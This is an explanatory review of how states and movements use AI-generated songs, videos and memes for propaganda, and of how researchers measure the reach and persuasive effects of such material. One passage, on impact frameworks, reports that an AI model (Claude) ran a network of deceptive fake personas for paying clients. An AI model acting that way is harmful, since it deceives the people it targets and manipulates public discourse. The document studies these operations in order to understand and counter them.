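# AI-generated music, video and memes in state and ideological influence operations

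## What cultural influence operations are and how their effects are measured

During the 2026 US-Israeli war with Iran, a group of Iranian video makers that now calls itself Explosive Media released "Narrative of Conquest", an AI-generated Lego-style animation. It shows the opening American and Israeli attack, then Iran's retaliatory strikes in the region (Tabriz, 2026, *Lego Propaganda*).

States, parties and extremist movements have long put political messages into songs, cartoons and jokes, and AI tools that turn a written request into music, images or video have made such material quick and cheap to produce. Researchers treat this messaging as one kind of influence operation. *What Makes an Influence Operation Malign?* (Yadav, Riedl and colleagues, 2023) defines influence operations as "organized attempts to affect an audience or an outcome toward a specific aim", which is broad enough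 to include a fast-food billboard or a polio vaccination drive. In politics, the term more narrowly means an organised effort by a state, party or movement to shape what a chosen audience thinks or does. A cultural influence operation does this through songs, videos, animations, jokes, images and memes that people consume for their own sake and not as news.

Propaganda is the material that a cultural influence operation spreads. Hard propaganda states its political message openly, in slogans or official news, while soft propaganda conveys it through drama, songs or comedy. In *Slopaganda*, Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard (2025) gave that name to the kind that generative AI has made common. The word combines "slop", slang for cheap, mass-produced AI content, with "propaganda".

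Operations also differ in how visible their origins are to the audience, which Yadav and colleagues treat as a scale. Overt material shows who made it. When Donald Trump demanded that Iran open the Strait of Hormuz, the Iranian embassy in Zimbabwe replied on X, under its own name, that it had lost the keys. RTÉ's *How Iran turned Lego videos and social media memes into weapons* cites this joke among many others. Covert material hides or disguises its sponsor. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US government paid the British public relations firm Bell Pottinger for a covert campaign worth $540 million, and the firm's staff made television segments that looked like the work of Arabic-language news networks. Concealment is useful to sponsors. Western governments quickly sanctioned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but anonymous AI-video campaigns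 give Moscow a "plausible deniability" that hampers any response, according to the researcher Sophie Williams-Dunning in RUSI's *The AI videos supercharging Russia's online disinformation campaigns* (2026).

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 conference paper, limits influence operations to efforts that rely at least partly on covert activity, which would exclude the embassy's joke. That definition seems too narrow for cultural material, much of which is published under its maker's name.

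A clip can also be obviously AI-generated without disclosing its sponsor. For example, viewers can easily tell that a Lego-style war film is artificial, but it is much harder to tell who ordered it, if anyone did. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) found that political content creators in India often made their use of AI obvious, because this lowered their legal and reputational risks and because they wanted to persuade people more than to deceive them.

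### Cultural artifacts and news-like material

A fake article, a cloned news site or a false news clip relies on the credibility of journalism, so it loses most of its effect once the audience learns that no newsroom produced it. The standard example is the Russian campaign that researchers call Operation Overload, Matryoshka or Storm-1679, which has run since at least September 2023. It typically produces short videos that combine the stolen logo of a broadcaster such as Euronews or DW with stock footage, overlaid text and ominous music. *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* (Meyer and Smirnova, 2026), written for the German research centre CeMAS, counted 141 such videos about German elections in two months of summer 2026. The videos made claims about 53 politicians, including false accusations of murder, corruption or addiction. By November, the network had moved on to Spain, according to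 The Insider's *Russia’s Matryoshka bot network launches new campaign ahead of Spanish general election* (2026).

People can laugh at a Lego Donald Trump without mistaking it for the real one. A fact-checker can ask Euronews whether it made a clip, but cannot check a joke or a chorus in a comparable way. The same AI tools can make both news-like and cultural material, so the technology does not determine which kind a clip is. Tabriz writes that during the 12-day war of 2025, networks with links to the Iranian state spread fake footage of missile strikes on Tel Aviv and of downed Israeli jets, some of it made with Google's video generator Veo 3, and that three of the videos drew more than 100 million views. Those clips count as news-like material because they were presented as real footage.

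### From a written request to a posted clip

A generator is an AI tool that makes music, video or images from a written request, called a prompt. With a text-to-video tool, the user describes a shot's setting, figures, action and visual style, and perhaps the camera movement. The software, which has learned from a large stock of videos paired with descriptions, typically starts from random noise and refines it step by step into frames that fit the prompt. The resulting shot is short and often flawed, with a melting hand or a flag in the wrong colours, so the user rewrites the prompt, tries again and keeps the best attempt. To make a two-minute film, someone arranges a series of these shots in ordinary editing software, adds music, captions or a voice-over, and uploads the result to Telegram, TikTok or X.

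Songs take less assembly. The user enters lyrics or a theme and names a style, and the tool returns a finished recording with voices and instruments. The user then picks a version, adds a title and cover image, and posts it to a video platform or sends it to streaming services through a distributor. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал reports hundreds of Russian war songs made with two such tools, Suno and Udio (*Россия заваливает стриминги ИИ-песнями с антиукраинской пропагандой и прославлением войны*, 2026).

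People still come up with the idea, choose what to use and bring the audience, but AI shortens production. Members of Explosive Media say they finish a two-minute video in under 24 hours. *Cheap Tricks*, a set of case studies by Graphika, a company that investigates online networks, found that AI had also increased the speed and scale of production in several mostly news-like operations, while the quality of the output stayed low.

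### The five links

Evidence that an operation worked has to cover production, distribution, exposure, effect and attribution. Official accounts, hired networks or ordinary users who enjoy the material may distribute it. Exposure means that people see or hear it. Effect is the influence of that exposure on their beliefs, mood, behaviour or perceived norms (what they suppose other people think or approve of). Attribution is the judgement, with a stated confidence, of who made, paid for or directed the campaign.

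Success at one stage of an influence operation is weak evidence of success at the next. Operation Overload is an especially good example because so many groups have tracked it. The operation clearly succeeds at producing material. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* (2025) recorded nearly 600 distinct pieces of falsified content since September 2024, which misused the identities of more than 180 people and institutions, and over 700 emails promoting this material to newsrooms and fact-checkers. The operation was less successful at distribution. *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, found that X had removed 73 percent of the posts sampled from the second quarter of 2025, and that TikTok and Bluesky had removed more than 90 percent.

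Posts that stay online often have high view counts. In *Illegal Russian influence operation continues to go unimpeded on X*, Nazari and Smirnova found that videos targeting the 2026 Swedish election had between 133,000 and 211,000 views per post. They attribute a substantial share of these views to the operation's own amplifying accounts and think few real Swedes engaged. ISD had earlier noticed TikTok posts with more likes than views, which no human audience produces.

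Averages can hide a single widely seen item, though. Most of the 135 items that ISD examined from early 2025 drew little attention, but one video, which falsely claimed that the American aid agency USAID had paid for celebrities to visit Ukraine, reached millions after accounts outside the network reposted it. "If one out of 100 videos gets traction, that's a win," ISD's Joseph Bodnar said. Such a video succeeds in distribution and exposure, but nobody can tell from its view count whether it changed what viewers thought about Ukraine.

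Contractors who run influence operations have a reason to count any attention as success, because they report to a client. Lyndell (2026), in *Putin's "Doppelgängers"*, drew on hacked correspondence from the Social Design Agency, the Russian contractor behind a related campaign of fake Western news stories. When American politicians repeated an invented story about a yacht for Ukraine's president, staff filed both the reposts and the debunkings in a folder for the Russian Presidential Administration. Lyndell concludes that the team has had more failures than successes.

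### Views, reach and exposure

Views are the number of plays, and platforms set their own rules for when a play counts. Reach is the number of different people who saw the content, and exposure is what a given person saw. If 200 people play a clip 1,000 times in total, it has 1,000 views, a reach of 200 and an average exposure of five plays. But if ten enthusiasts (or ten bots) played it 81 times each and the other 190 people played it once, the average is still five, although the typical person saw it once and nobody saw it five times.

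In the best-known influence operation, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation with close links to the government, ran social media accounts in 2016 that posed as Americans. Twitter later put the agency's content at 288 million views over two and a half months, and Facebook said that 126 million of its users could have seen such content over two years. Twitter's figure is for views and Facebook's is for potential reach, so the larger number does not mean a larger audience. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, estimated that the agency and other Russia-sponsored accounts could have reached at least 32 million American Twitter users. Facebook had about three and a half times as many American users as Twitter, so the two campaigns could have reached roughly the same share of each platform's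 American users.

Eady and colleagues then measured exposure by repeatedly surveying 1,496 American Twitter users during the election campaign and collecting the posts that appeared in their timelines. One percent of the respondents accounted for 70 percent of all exposures to the Russian accounts. In the last month before the election, respondents were exposed to an average of about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians, and the median respondent had none in any week. Most of the audience already leaned the way the Russian accounts were pushing, and self-described strong Republicans received roughly nine times as many of their posts as Democrats or independents did.

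The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in users' positions on issues, polarisation or voting. This is good evidence against large effects on those users. It is weaker evidence about small effects, because the researchers could not assign exposure at random and users may not have read the posts in their timelines. The study also covered posts on only one platform, not songs or animations, and did not measure any effect the campaign had through journalists' coverage of it.

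Messages that get similar exposure can have different effects. Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026), in *Foreign influencer operations*, built a working copy of TikTok and had about 8,600 Americans spend four minutes on it. Some feeds contained clips from Chinese state media, some contained clips by entertaining pro-China influencers, and the rest had neither. Among participants who could skip clips, the average influencer clip played to 28 percent of its length and the average state-media clip to 27 percent. Despite this similar watch time, influencers raised favourability towards China while state media lowered it. Neither changed how many people clicked through to a petition condemning the Chinese government over Tiananmen. The experiment does not isolate entertainment as the cause of the difference in favourability, because the influencers also differed from state media in who they were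 and what they said.

### Three units of effect size

Effect size is how much a message changes an outcome, and researchers report it in different units that look alike.

The simplest way to express an effect is in percentage points. If 400 of 1,000 people who watched a clip support a ceasefire, compared with 370 of 1,000 who watched something neutral, the effect is three percentage points (40% minus 37%). A headline writer could call the same result an eight percent rise, since 30 is about eight percent of 370.

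Many outcomes are ratings, and researchers report effects on them in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. If a comparison group rates a leader 50 on average on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20, and viewers average 54, the effect is 4 divided by 20, or 0.2 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average viewer then rates the leader higher than about 58 percent of the comparison group does, instead of 50 percent. Incerti and colleagues report raw scale points, finding that each extra minute of influencer video was associated with a rise of 0.1 on a four-point scale. How large that effect is depends on the spread of answers. If the standard deviation were 0.8, the effect would be 0.125 standard deviations.

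A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. If a survey finds a correlation of 0.1 between the hours people spend on patriotic songs and their approval of a war, squaring it gives 0.01, so listening time accounts for one percent of the variation in approval. For two groups of equal size, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1, so a paper reporting "0.2" and another reporting "0.1" may have found effects of the same size. The survey leaves more doubt than an experiment would about whether the songs raise approval, because people who already approve of the war may seek them out.

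A small effect can matter when a clip reaches many people. An effect of three percentage points amounts to six people in an audience of 200 and 300,000 in an audience of ten million, provided that it holds outside the laboratory and lasts.

### Which studies speak to which link

Researchers learn about production from leaked documents, company reports and tests of generators. Monitoring groups such as CeMAS and ISD study distribution by following accounts and collecting posts. To attribute a campaign, investigators combine such traces with leaks, but attribution may remain incomplete even for a famous campaign. Meyer lists overlaps in tactics and networks that suggest a link between Operation Overload and two Russian companies, the Social Design Agency and Struktura. The French agency Viginum, however, describes the campaign only as pro-Russian, and Nazari and Smirnova write that its operators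 remain unidentified.

Most scores of "impact" also rely on distribution data. The Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo published in 2020, sorts operations into six categories by whether they stay on one platform and in one community or spread to several, including traditional media and policy debates. Brookings describes its advantage as not requiring analysts to measure changes in the target audience's behaviour. Analysts can therefore use it within days, but it cannot show whether an operation changed what people did. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* (2025) separates potential impact, which analysts infer from reach and engagement, from effective impact, meaning changed attitudes or actions, and finds that most of the six frameworks it compares do not clearly separate the two. The Breakout Scale can also underrate operations that do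 not need to go viral. The *New Toolkit* paper gives the example of a network of fake personas that Anthropic found its model Claude running for paying clients in 2025, which sought to build relationships and become part of online communities.

Measuring exposure requires data on individuals, such as the timelines that Eady and colleagues collected. Measuring effects requires comparing people who received the material with similar people who did not, where random assignment or an accident, such as the range of a television transmitter, determined who received it. *Measuring the Effects of Influence Operations* (Bateman, Hickok and colleagues, 2021) summarises a review of 82 studies that met this kind of standard. Some operations changed beliefs or behaviour, but 74 percent of the studies covered traditional mass media, only 21 covered social media, and just one tested whether a foreign government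 had swayed voters through social media (it found no effect). The studies measured effects over days or years, but none over the weeks or months that an election campaign lasts.

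## Theories of why entertainment might persuade differently from news

Eady and colleagues looked for effects of Russia's 2016 campaign on issue positions, polarisation and voting. A song or a joke could leave all of those unchanged and still serve its sponsor, for example by making opponents feel outnumbered. The outcomes a study should measure therefore depend on how entertainment influences people, which researchers disagree about. Psychologists have mostly asked how stories get past an audience's objections. Political scientists who study dictatorships often conclude that propaganda can work without convincing anyone, and sceptics doubt that entertainment influences many people at all.

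### Stories that get past objections

A reader of an editorial about sanctions can compare its claims with what they already know and silently object, which psychologists call counterarguing. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) proposed that readers do this less when they are absorbed in a story. They called this absorption "transportation", a state in which attention, mental imagery and emotion all focus on the story's events. A transported reader may not notice someone entering the room, and may also lose sight of facts that contradict the story.

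Green and Brock expected transportation to change beliefs partly by reducing counterarguing. They drew on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who held that people believe what they read by default and that disbelief takes extra effort. An absorbed reader has little wish to stop and make that effort, and a story that only implies its conclusions gives few prompts to do so. The events may also feel like the reader's own experience, which strongly shapes attitudes, and readers may adopt the opinions of characters they like. In Green and Brock's experiments, more absorbed readers held beliefs closer to the story's, and labelling the story as fact or fiction generally made no difference.

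The result about labels may not apply to propaganda. Readers learn from a fiction label that the events did not happen, but not who commissioned the story or why. Green and Brock thought that someone who knew an advertiser was making false claims would be unlikely to suspend disbelief. Transportation theory therefore leaves open whether naming a state sponsor would weaken a film's effect.

The theory also leaves out much cultural material. It applies to viewers and listeners as well as readers, but Green and Brock define a narrative as having a plot, with a beginning, middle and end and some question or conflict to resolve. "Narrative of Conquest" has a plot, the Iranian embassy's joke about the lost keys barely has one, and most image memes and choruses have none.

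According to Green and Appel (2024), how absorbed people become in a story depends on the person, the text and the situation. In Green's *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds* (2004), 152 students read about a gay man attending his college fraternity reunion. Those who found the story more realistic were more absorbed, as were those who already knew something about its themes. If the same is true of war films, they may absorb mainly people who already follow the war, many of whom will have taken a side.

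*Entertainment-Education and Elaboration Likelihood* (Slater and Rouner, 2002) adapts the elaboration likelihood model, then the leading account of persuasion, to entertainment-education, the practice of writing health or social messages into soap operas and other dramas. In the original model, people who care about a topic weigh the arguments, while others rely on cues such as the speaker's expertise. In the extended version, absorption in the plot and response to the characters largely take the place of interest in the topic. A viewer's prior involvement with the topic should then matter less, and viewers should raise fewer objections to a message that contradicts their opinions than they would if it were presented as an argument.

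In theory, entertainment can shift the views of even people who oppose its message. A viewer who supports Ukraine might argue with a Russian news report about incompetent Ukrainian commanders, but watch a drama about an abandoned Ukrainian soldier to the end. This only works if the political content stays implicit. In Slater and Rouner's model, a viewer's absorption in the story also depends on an appealing storyline and good production, so a clip with distorted hands and a leader's name in every line should do poorly.

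*Toward a Theory of Entertainment Persuasion* (2008), by the communication researcher Emily Moyer-Gusé, matches kinds of resistance to persuasion with the features of stories that might overcome them. People often feel reactance, an irritated urge to do the opposite, when someone tells them what to think. A story should provoke less of it because its intent to persuade is harder to see, and because a character who feels like a friend seems less bossy than an official. Identifying with a character should reduce counterarguing, as absorption in a story does. A character who resembles the viewer can weaken the feeling that "it won't happen to me" and change the viewer's idea of what other people consider normal.

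Moyer-Gusé also expected enjoyment to overcome avoidance. This matters for influence operations because people who skip government news may still watch a government-funded drama. An experiment that makes every participant watch the same clip cannot detect this advantage because no one can avoid the clip. Participants in the TikTok experiment by Incerti and colleagues could skip videos, but they watched influencers for only slightly longer than state media, which is mild evidence against the idea.

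If reactance depends on noticing an attempt to persuade, disclosing the sponsor should bring some of it back. Writers of health dramas face a similar problem when they add an epilogue that spells out the lesson. According to *Reinforcement or Reactance?* (2012), such an epilogue can clarify a message that viewers might otherwise miss, or provoke the resistance that the story had avoided.

### Jokes and choruses

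Jokes seldom have enough plot to absorb anyone, but they may suppress objections in another way. To get a joke, the listener has to supply the assumption behind the punchline. A joke about a senile president, for example, works only if the listener thinks of senility. Dannagal Young, who studies political humour, argued in 2008 that this effort leaves less capacity for disputing the assumption.

*All Joking Aside* (2007), by Nabi, Moyer-Gusé and Byrne, proposed that audiences attend closely to a funny message and argue with it less, but then discount it as "just a joke" when they form an opinion on the issue. These effects could cancel out, at least on the day people see the message.

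People who dismiss a joke at first may still be persuaded by it later. In wartime research for the US Army, Carl Hovland and colleagues found that a film about the Battle of Britain had changed some opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. They called this the sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people remember a message separately from their reason for distrusting it, and forget the reason sooner. Someone might laugh at a meme of a minister stuffing aid money into a suitcase, dismiss it, and a month later vaguely recall that the minister was involved in some aid scandal. A survey taken the same day would miss that effect. But the viewer would have to absorb the accusation and remember it for longer than they remember that it was a joke, which seems unlikely for a meme seen for two seconds.

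Songs have the advantage of repetition. Few people read a news article twice, but they may play a song they like dozens of times, and the chorus repeats within each play. The psychologist Robert Zajonc showed in 1968 that people tend to like things more simply because they have encountered them often. Lynn Hasher and colleagues found in 1977 that people rate repeated statements as more likely to be true. The common explanation is that people find familiar statements easier to process and mistake this ease for a sign of truth. Rhyme and melody should make the words even easier to process. After many plays, a chorus claiming that a city "was always ours" might come to seem obvious, even if no single play persuaded the listener.

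This account has gaps when applied to propaganda. Listeners may grow to like the tune but not the claim, especially if the lyrics are in a foreign language. People also tire of songs and do not choose to replay bad ones, so an unpopular song needs someone else to repeat it, such as a state radio station. Songs can also recur through social media. TikTok links videos that use the same sound, so a few bars of a war song can play under many unrelated scenes. *Networked masterplots* (Geboers and Pilipets, 2024) used these links to study the role of music in propagandist videos shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

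### Propaganda that need not convince anyone

Chinese state television broadcasts the news programme *Xinwen Lianbo* every evening, and many citizens dislike and ridicule it. The political scientist Haifeng Huang argued in 2015 that such programmes can still serve the government. Imposing dull, unpersuasive material on a whole country takes resources and organisation, so citizens who notice this may conclude that the state is too strong to challenge, even if their opinion of it doesn't improve.

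Huang's first evidence came from compulsory political education at a Chinese university. The blog post *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), which has the same title as Huang's article, describes the study. Only 8 percent of the students surveyed said they studied even somewhat actively for these courses. Students who remembered more of the content were no more satisfied with the government, but they were less willing to take part in dissent.

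The post suggests that the better students may have had a more accurate idea of the government's strength. A comment signed "HF" replies that the analysis controlled for academic standing, so differences in recall between similar students reflect how much of the teaching each happened to absorb. This only partly answers the objection, because a student who pays attention in a tedious compulsory class may be more cautious towards authority than an equally able student who sleeps through it. Huang (2018), in *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda*, avoided this problem by assigning messages at random, and found that crude propaganda worsened Chinese internet users' opinions of the regime while also making them less willing to protest.

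The theory may not extend far to entertainment. Huang developed it for hard propaganda, and classes engaging artistic work as soft propaganda, which can persuade. Mattingly and Yao (2022), in *How Soft Propaganda Persuades*, note that a growing share of authoritarian propaganda budgets now goes to material that does not fit the intimidation account. A covert song cannot signal a state's strength unless someone exposes the sponsor. Cheap AI production weakens the signal further, because a display is impressive only if a weak state could not afford it. Making every school play one generated song would be better evidence of power than producing hundreds of them, if one person with a subscription could have made them all.

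Propaganda may also influence people through their beliefs about its effect on others. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison observed in 1983 that people tend to think the media influence others more than themselves. Albert Gunther and Douglas Storey later called the consequences of such beliefs "the influence of presumed influence". Protesting alone is dangerous, so a person who finds a patriotic song ridiculous may stay at home because the neighbours seem to believe it.

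Entertainment is well suited to changing perceived norms because its popularity is highly visible. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), Michael Chwe argued that public ceremonies and widely watched broadcasts help people coordinate because each viewer knows that others are watching too. Personalised feeds weaken this shared knowledge, since two neighbours may see entirely different clips, but a hit that everyone knows restores it. Bought views could distort people's sense of public opinion as much as real ones do. On this account, learning that a song's audience was fake should weaken its influence more than learning that a government wrote it.

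For people who already sympathise with a cause, a meme may mainly be a way to show that they belong. According to social identity theory, which Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s, people draw part of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to and tend to favour those groups. Sharing an in-joke marks membership, and laughing together at an opponent brings people closer.

In *Ambient Propaganda*, Noordenbos and Tuters (2026) studied apparently grassroots TikTok users who supported the Kremlin early in the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Many posted videos featuring the letter Z, the symbol of support for the war. They conclude that the Z validated and activated a mood of resentful nationalism that had been building for years, rather than introducing a new political stance. If they are right, people might become more willing to show support for the war without changing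 the opinions they give in surveys.

People who share a clip also do some of the propagandist's work. Wanless and Berk (2019), in *The Audience is the Amplifier*, call this participatory propaganda, which they identified in the 2016 US election and later found in the UK and Canada. Propagandists use personal data to tailor provocative messages and push them into receptive online communities. Members add to and spread whatever fits their world view, usually without realising whose agenda they are helping, and traditional media may then cover the result.

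Gregory Asmolov, who also uses the term, centres the theory on action. In an essay for the analysis site Re: Russia, he describes propaganda as a deliberate effort to support a particular course of action by shaping how a person relates to their surroundings. He distinguishes the socialisation of propaganda, in which people take part in it together, from its internalisation, in which it becomes part of their own world view. Someone might share a clip because it is funny and only later, if at all, come to hold its politics.

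Asmolov's approach helps explain messages that don't seem to form a coherent set of beliefs. Russian wartime propaganda has warned citizens of Western aggression while forbidding them to call the war a war. Asmolov thinks this contradiction is useful because it keeps most people passive while leaving the state able to mobilise them later. However, he attributes the effectiveness of Russian propaganda at home mainly to the intimidation of dissenters, which does not apply to a teenager in Madrid who shares a Lego war film. Sharing is also an ambiguous measure of persuasion, since people repost things to mock them.

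Marcus Bösch's *Postdigital Propaganda* (2026) is a dissertation on TikTok whose title refers to the idea that digital media have become ordinary. It focuses on platforms rather than individual users. Recommendation systems now select posts largely by the emotional and behavioural response they provoke, and less by who follows whom. As a result, a soldier's skit set to a Minions soundtrack, a fan edit of a politician and an AI-generated picture of babies riding eagles all spread in the same way, whether or not a state ordered them. Bösch argues that political alignment arises from the interaction of platform infrastructure, emotion, repeated participation by users and plausible synthetic media.

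Bösch concludes that whether content is visible and politically productive matters more than who made it and why. This is a convincing account of distribution and helps explain why silly material that makes no factual claim spreads so widely. It is much less informative about effects, since Bösch deliberately does not ask how individual acts of persuasion work.

### Reasons to expect little

In *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960), Joseph Klapper argued that the media usually reinforce what audiences already think, because people choose material that suits their views and reinterpret or forget the rest. Hugo Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) argues similarly that people are good at rejecting claims that clash with what they know and that most attempts at mass persuasion fail. An article in War on the Rocks says that digital influence operations rarely change beliefs and mostly confirm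 them. The Russian accounts' mostly sympathetic audience in 2016 is consistent with this view.

People may be especially selective about entertainment. Someone who wants the news may put up with a broadcaster they dislike, but they can easily replace an annoying song with another. A feed that learns from skipped clips will soon stop offering similar ones. Moyer-Gusé instead expects enjoyment to draw in people who would otherwise avoid the subject. Either effect could occur, depending on how soon a clip's politics becomes obvious.

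According to John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), people resist a message that conflicts with their values only if they know enough to notice the conflict. This seems to favour entertainment, which can disguise its politics. The sceptics' best argument is that the better a clip hides its point, the fewer viewers will grasp it. Satire can also be misread. In a 1974 study of the American sitcom *All in the Family*, Neil Vidmar and Milton Rokeach found that prejudiced viewers tended to side with the bigot the show was mocking. Supporters of transportation theory can reply that a story leaves impressions, for instance that a certain army's officers are corrupt, even if the viewer never identifies a message.

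Audiences may also take in hardly anything. The historian Paul Veyne, quoted in *Propaganda as Signaling*, noted that people standing below Trajan's Column in Rome cannot make out most of its carvings, which depict the conquest of Dacia in 184 scenes. He doubted that many ancient Romans circled it 23 times looking up, and thought the column displayed the emperor's glory by its sheer excess. So audience inattention counts against theories of persuasion but not against the signalling theory.

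Soft propaganda may have drawbacks for the state. In *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda*, Zhang and Liu (2025) measured its rise in Chinese digital media and argue that it has limits and unintended drawbacks when people are already overloaded with information.

Entertainment may still have some effect. Reinforcing existing views can keep supporters loyal or get them to vote, and people can be easier to persuade on subjects where they have no opinion to defend. A Spanish viewer who has never heard of a particular Ukrainian minister has little reason to resist a joke about him.

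### Rival predictions

Few of these writers say how long an effect should last, so several entries in that column are inferences from the proposed mechanism. One clip could also persuade through more than one mechanism. Experiments are most informative where the theories make conflicting predictions, for example about whether a message changes the views of people who oppose it at all.

| Theory | Who should move | On what outcome | For how long | Should knowing the source matter? |
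|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation | People absorbed in the story | Beliefs the story implies, liking for its characters | At least briefly | A fiction label should matter little, but a warning about a deceptive sponsor might |
| Extended elaboration likelihood | Opponents and the uninterested as well as supporters | Attitudes and behaviour | Unspecified | Yes, if it makes the message explicit |
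| Overcoming resistance | People who would avoid or resent an open appeal | Attitudes, sense of personal risk, perceived norms, behaviour | Unspecified | Yes, because it reveals the intent to persuade |
| Discounted jokes | People who took in the point but dismissed it | Attitudes | Little at first, more after some weeks | At first, then less as people forget it |
| Repetition | Frequent listeners | Liking, familiarity, sense that a claim is true | Builds up over repeated plays | Little |
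| Signal of strength | Citizens living under the state, including its critics | Belief in the state's power, willingness to protest | While the state still looks strong | Yes, since the signal needs a visible source |
| Perceived norms | People unsure what others think | Estimates of others' opinions, willingness to speak or act | While the material looks popular | Less than learning that the audience was fake |
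| Group identity | Existing sympathisers | Loyalty, public displays of support, hostility to opponents | Short surges that new material can renew | Mainly if the source is an outsider |
| Participatory propaganda | Users whose world view it suits | Sharing, remixing and other action, perhaps beliefs later | Grows with continued participation | It might stop some people from sharing |
| Postdigital propaganda | Audiences of whole platforms | What is visible, political mood and alignment | While feeds keep rewarding it | Little |
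| Sceptical account | Mostly supporters and people with no prior view | Slight reinforcement | Briefly | Little, since opponents already reject the message |

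## Laboratory and survey experiments with stories, humour, video and songs

The conclusions an experiment supports about these predictions depend on what its comparison group received. In most experiments, that group saw nothing or a clip about an unrelated subject, so the results show only whether the entertainment persuades at all. A ministry choosing between a cartoon and a communiqué needs to know which would persuade better, and testing that requires giving the comparison group the same message as a speech or a leaflet. Nearly all the experiments also used material made by people rather than by AI.

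### Stories compared with nothing

*Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) averaged the results of studies that compared people who received a story with people who did not, giving more weight to the more precise studies. Receiving a story had a correlation of 0.17 with beliefs that matched it (37 studies, 7,376 people), 0.19 with attitudes (40 studies, 7,132 people), 0.17 with intentions (28 studies, 5,211 people) and 0.23 with behaviour (5 studies, 978 people). With groups of equal size, these correlations correspond to effects of roughly 0.35 to 0.47 standard deviations. An effect of 0.35 would place the average person who received the story above about 64 percent of the comparison group. The figure for behaviour is the largest but the least reliable, because it comes from the fewest people.

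*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025), a newer meta-analysis, found smaller effects. It covers randomised experiments with films, television and radio from 2009 to 2020, involving 24,380 people in 12 countries. Stories had an average persuasive effect of 0.24 standard deviations compared with no message or an unrelated one. The setting of the experiments may explain part of the gap between the two meta-analyses. The average effect was 0.32 in laboratory experiments, close to Braddock and Dillard's estimates, but 0.11 in field experiments, which was too imprecise to rule out zero. Field experiments supplied 44 percent of the newer meta-analysis's findings.

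Few of these stories resembled state propaganda. Of the 63 comparisons between a story and either no message or an unrelated one, 28 measured health outcomes and 22 measured stigma against groups such as migrants or people with HIV. Even a viewer with doubts about vaccination probably has less reason to resist a film about it than a Ukrainian has to resist a Russian war drama. A few experiments were closer to politics. One tested whether dystopian films such as *The Hunger Games* affect support for radical political action, and another tested whether conspiracy-themed fiction makes people endorse conspiracy theories. Rahmani and colleagues note that stories rarely change people's broad values. Stories change opinions about the specific issues they portray, so a drama about corrupt officers might damage an army's reputation without making anyone more authoritarian.

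Dramas that governments, charities or researchers commissioned to change minds had almost the same average effect (0.23) as films and programmes made mainly to entertain (0.24). This suggests that a persuasive purpose does not make a story less effective. However, researchers tested most of the commissioned dramas in the field and most of the entertainment in laboratories, and the two kinds covered different topics, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

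Evidence on how long the effects last is mixed. The average effect was 0.27 when researchers measured outcomes immediately, as they did for about two-thirds of the findings, and 0.20 when they waited between a week and two years. These averages come from different sets of studies, so the small difference between them doesn't establish that the effects fade slowly. The effect declined in almost all of the studies that questioned people both soon after the story and much later.

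A story's persuasive effect may also depend on its format. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* pooled 25 studies with 9,330 people and found a correlation of only 0.063 between narratives and persuasion, or about 0.13 standard deviations. The effect was detectable for audio and video stories but not for printed ones. Much of the classic research on transportation (absorption in a story) used written stories, so it may be a poor guide to how well a film persuades.

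### Stories compared with a plain message

Only 14 of the experiments that Rahmani and colleagues collected gave the comparison group the same information without a story. In one, some women watched a drama about detecting cervical cancer and others watched an instructional film. The table shows the average effects for both kinds of comparison in standard deviations, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. These intervals are roughly the range of values compatible with the data.

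| Outcome | Story compared with nothing or an unrelated message | Story compared with a plain message |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | 0.28 (0.15 to 0.40) | 0.44 (−0.54 to 1.43) |
| Beliefs | 0.32 (0.08 to 0.55) | 0.01 (−0.32 to 0.34) |
| Intentions | 0.30 (0.11 to 0.48) | 0.11 (−0.25 to 0.47) |
| Behaviour | 0.21 (0.01 to 0.41) | 0.14 (−0.16 to 0.44) |
| Importance given to the issue | 0.16 (−0.13 to 0.46) | No studies |
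| Perceived norms | 0.06 (−0.19 to 0.30) | 0.08 (−1.86 to 2.01) |
| All outcomes | 0.24 (0.14 to 0.33) | 0.23 (−0.13 to 0.60) |

The 14 experiments comparing stories with plain messages are probably too few to give a reliable average. The interval for that average ranges from stories being slightly worse than plain messages to much better. The average is also nearly identical to the one for stories compared with no message, which would mean that plain messages have no effect if both averages were accurate.

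Other comparisons suggest that any advantage of stories depends on the outcome measured. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, a meta-analysis of health messages, found that statistics changed beliefs and attitudes more, while personal stories changed intentions more. In studies that also measured effects after a delay, stories changed attitudes and intentions more than plain messages did, but not beliefs. These results weakly support the theories of transportation and extended elaboration likelihood, which predict that people resist stories less than arguments. It would be more informative to compare the effects among people who reject the message, but these averages combine hostile, friendly and indifferent audiences.

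### Political video compared with text

People who fear fake video often assume that video persuades in a way that text cannot. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, using 7,609 Americans and 72 short clips. Of these clips, 48 were professionally made political advertisements on subjects such as climate change and the minimum wage, and 24 were widely viewed YouTube clips about COVID-19. For each clip, participants were randomly assigned to watch it, read a transcript that also described the images, or receive nothing.

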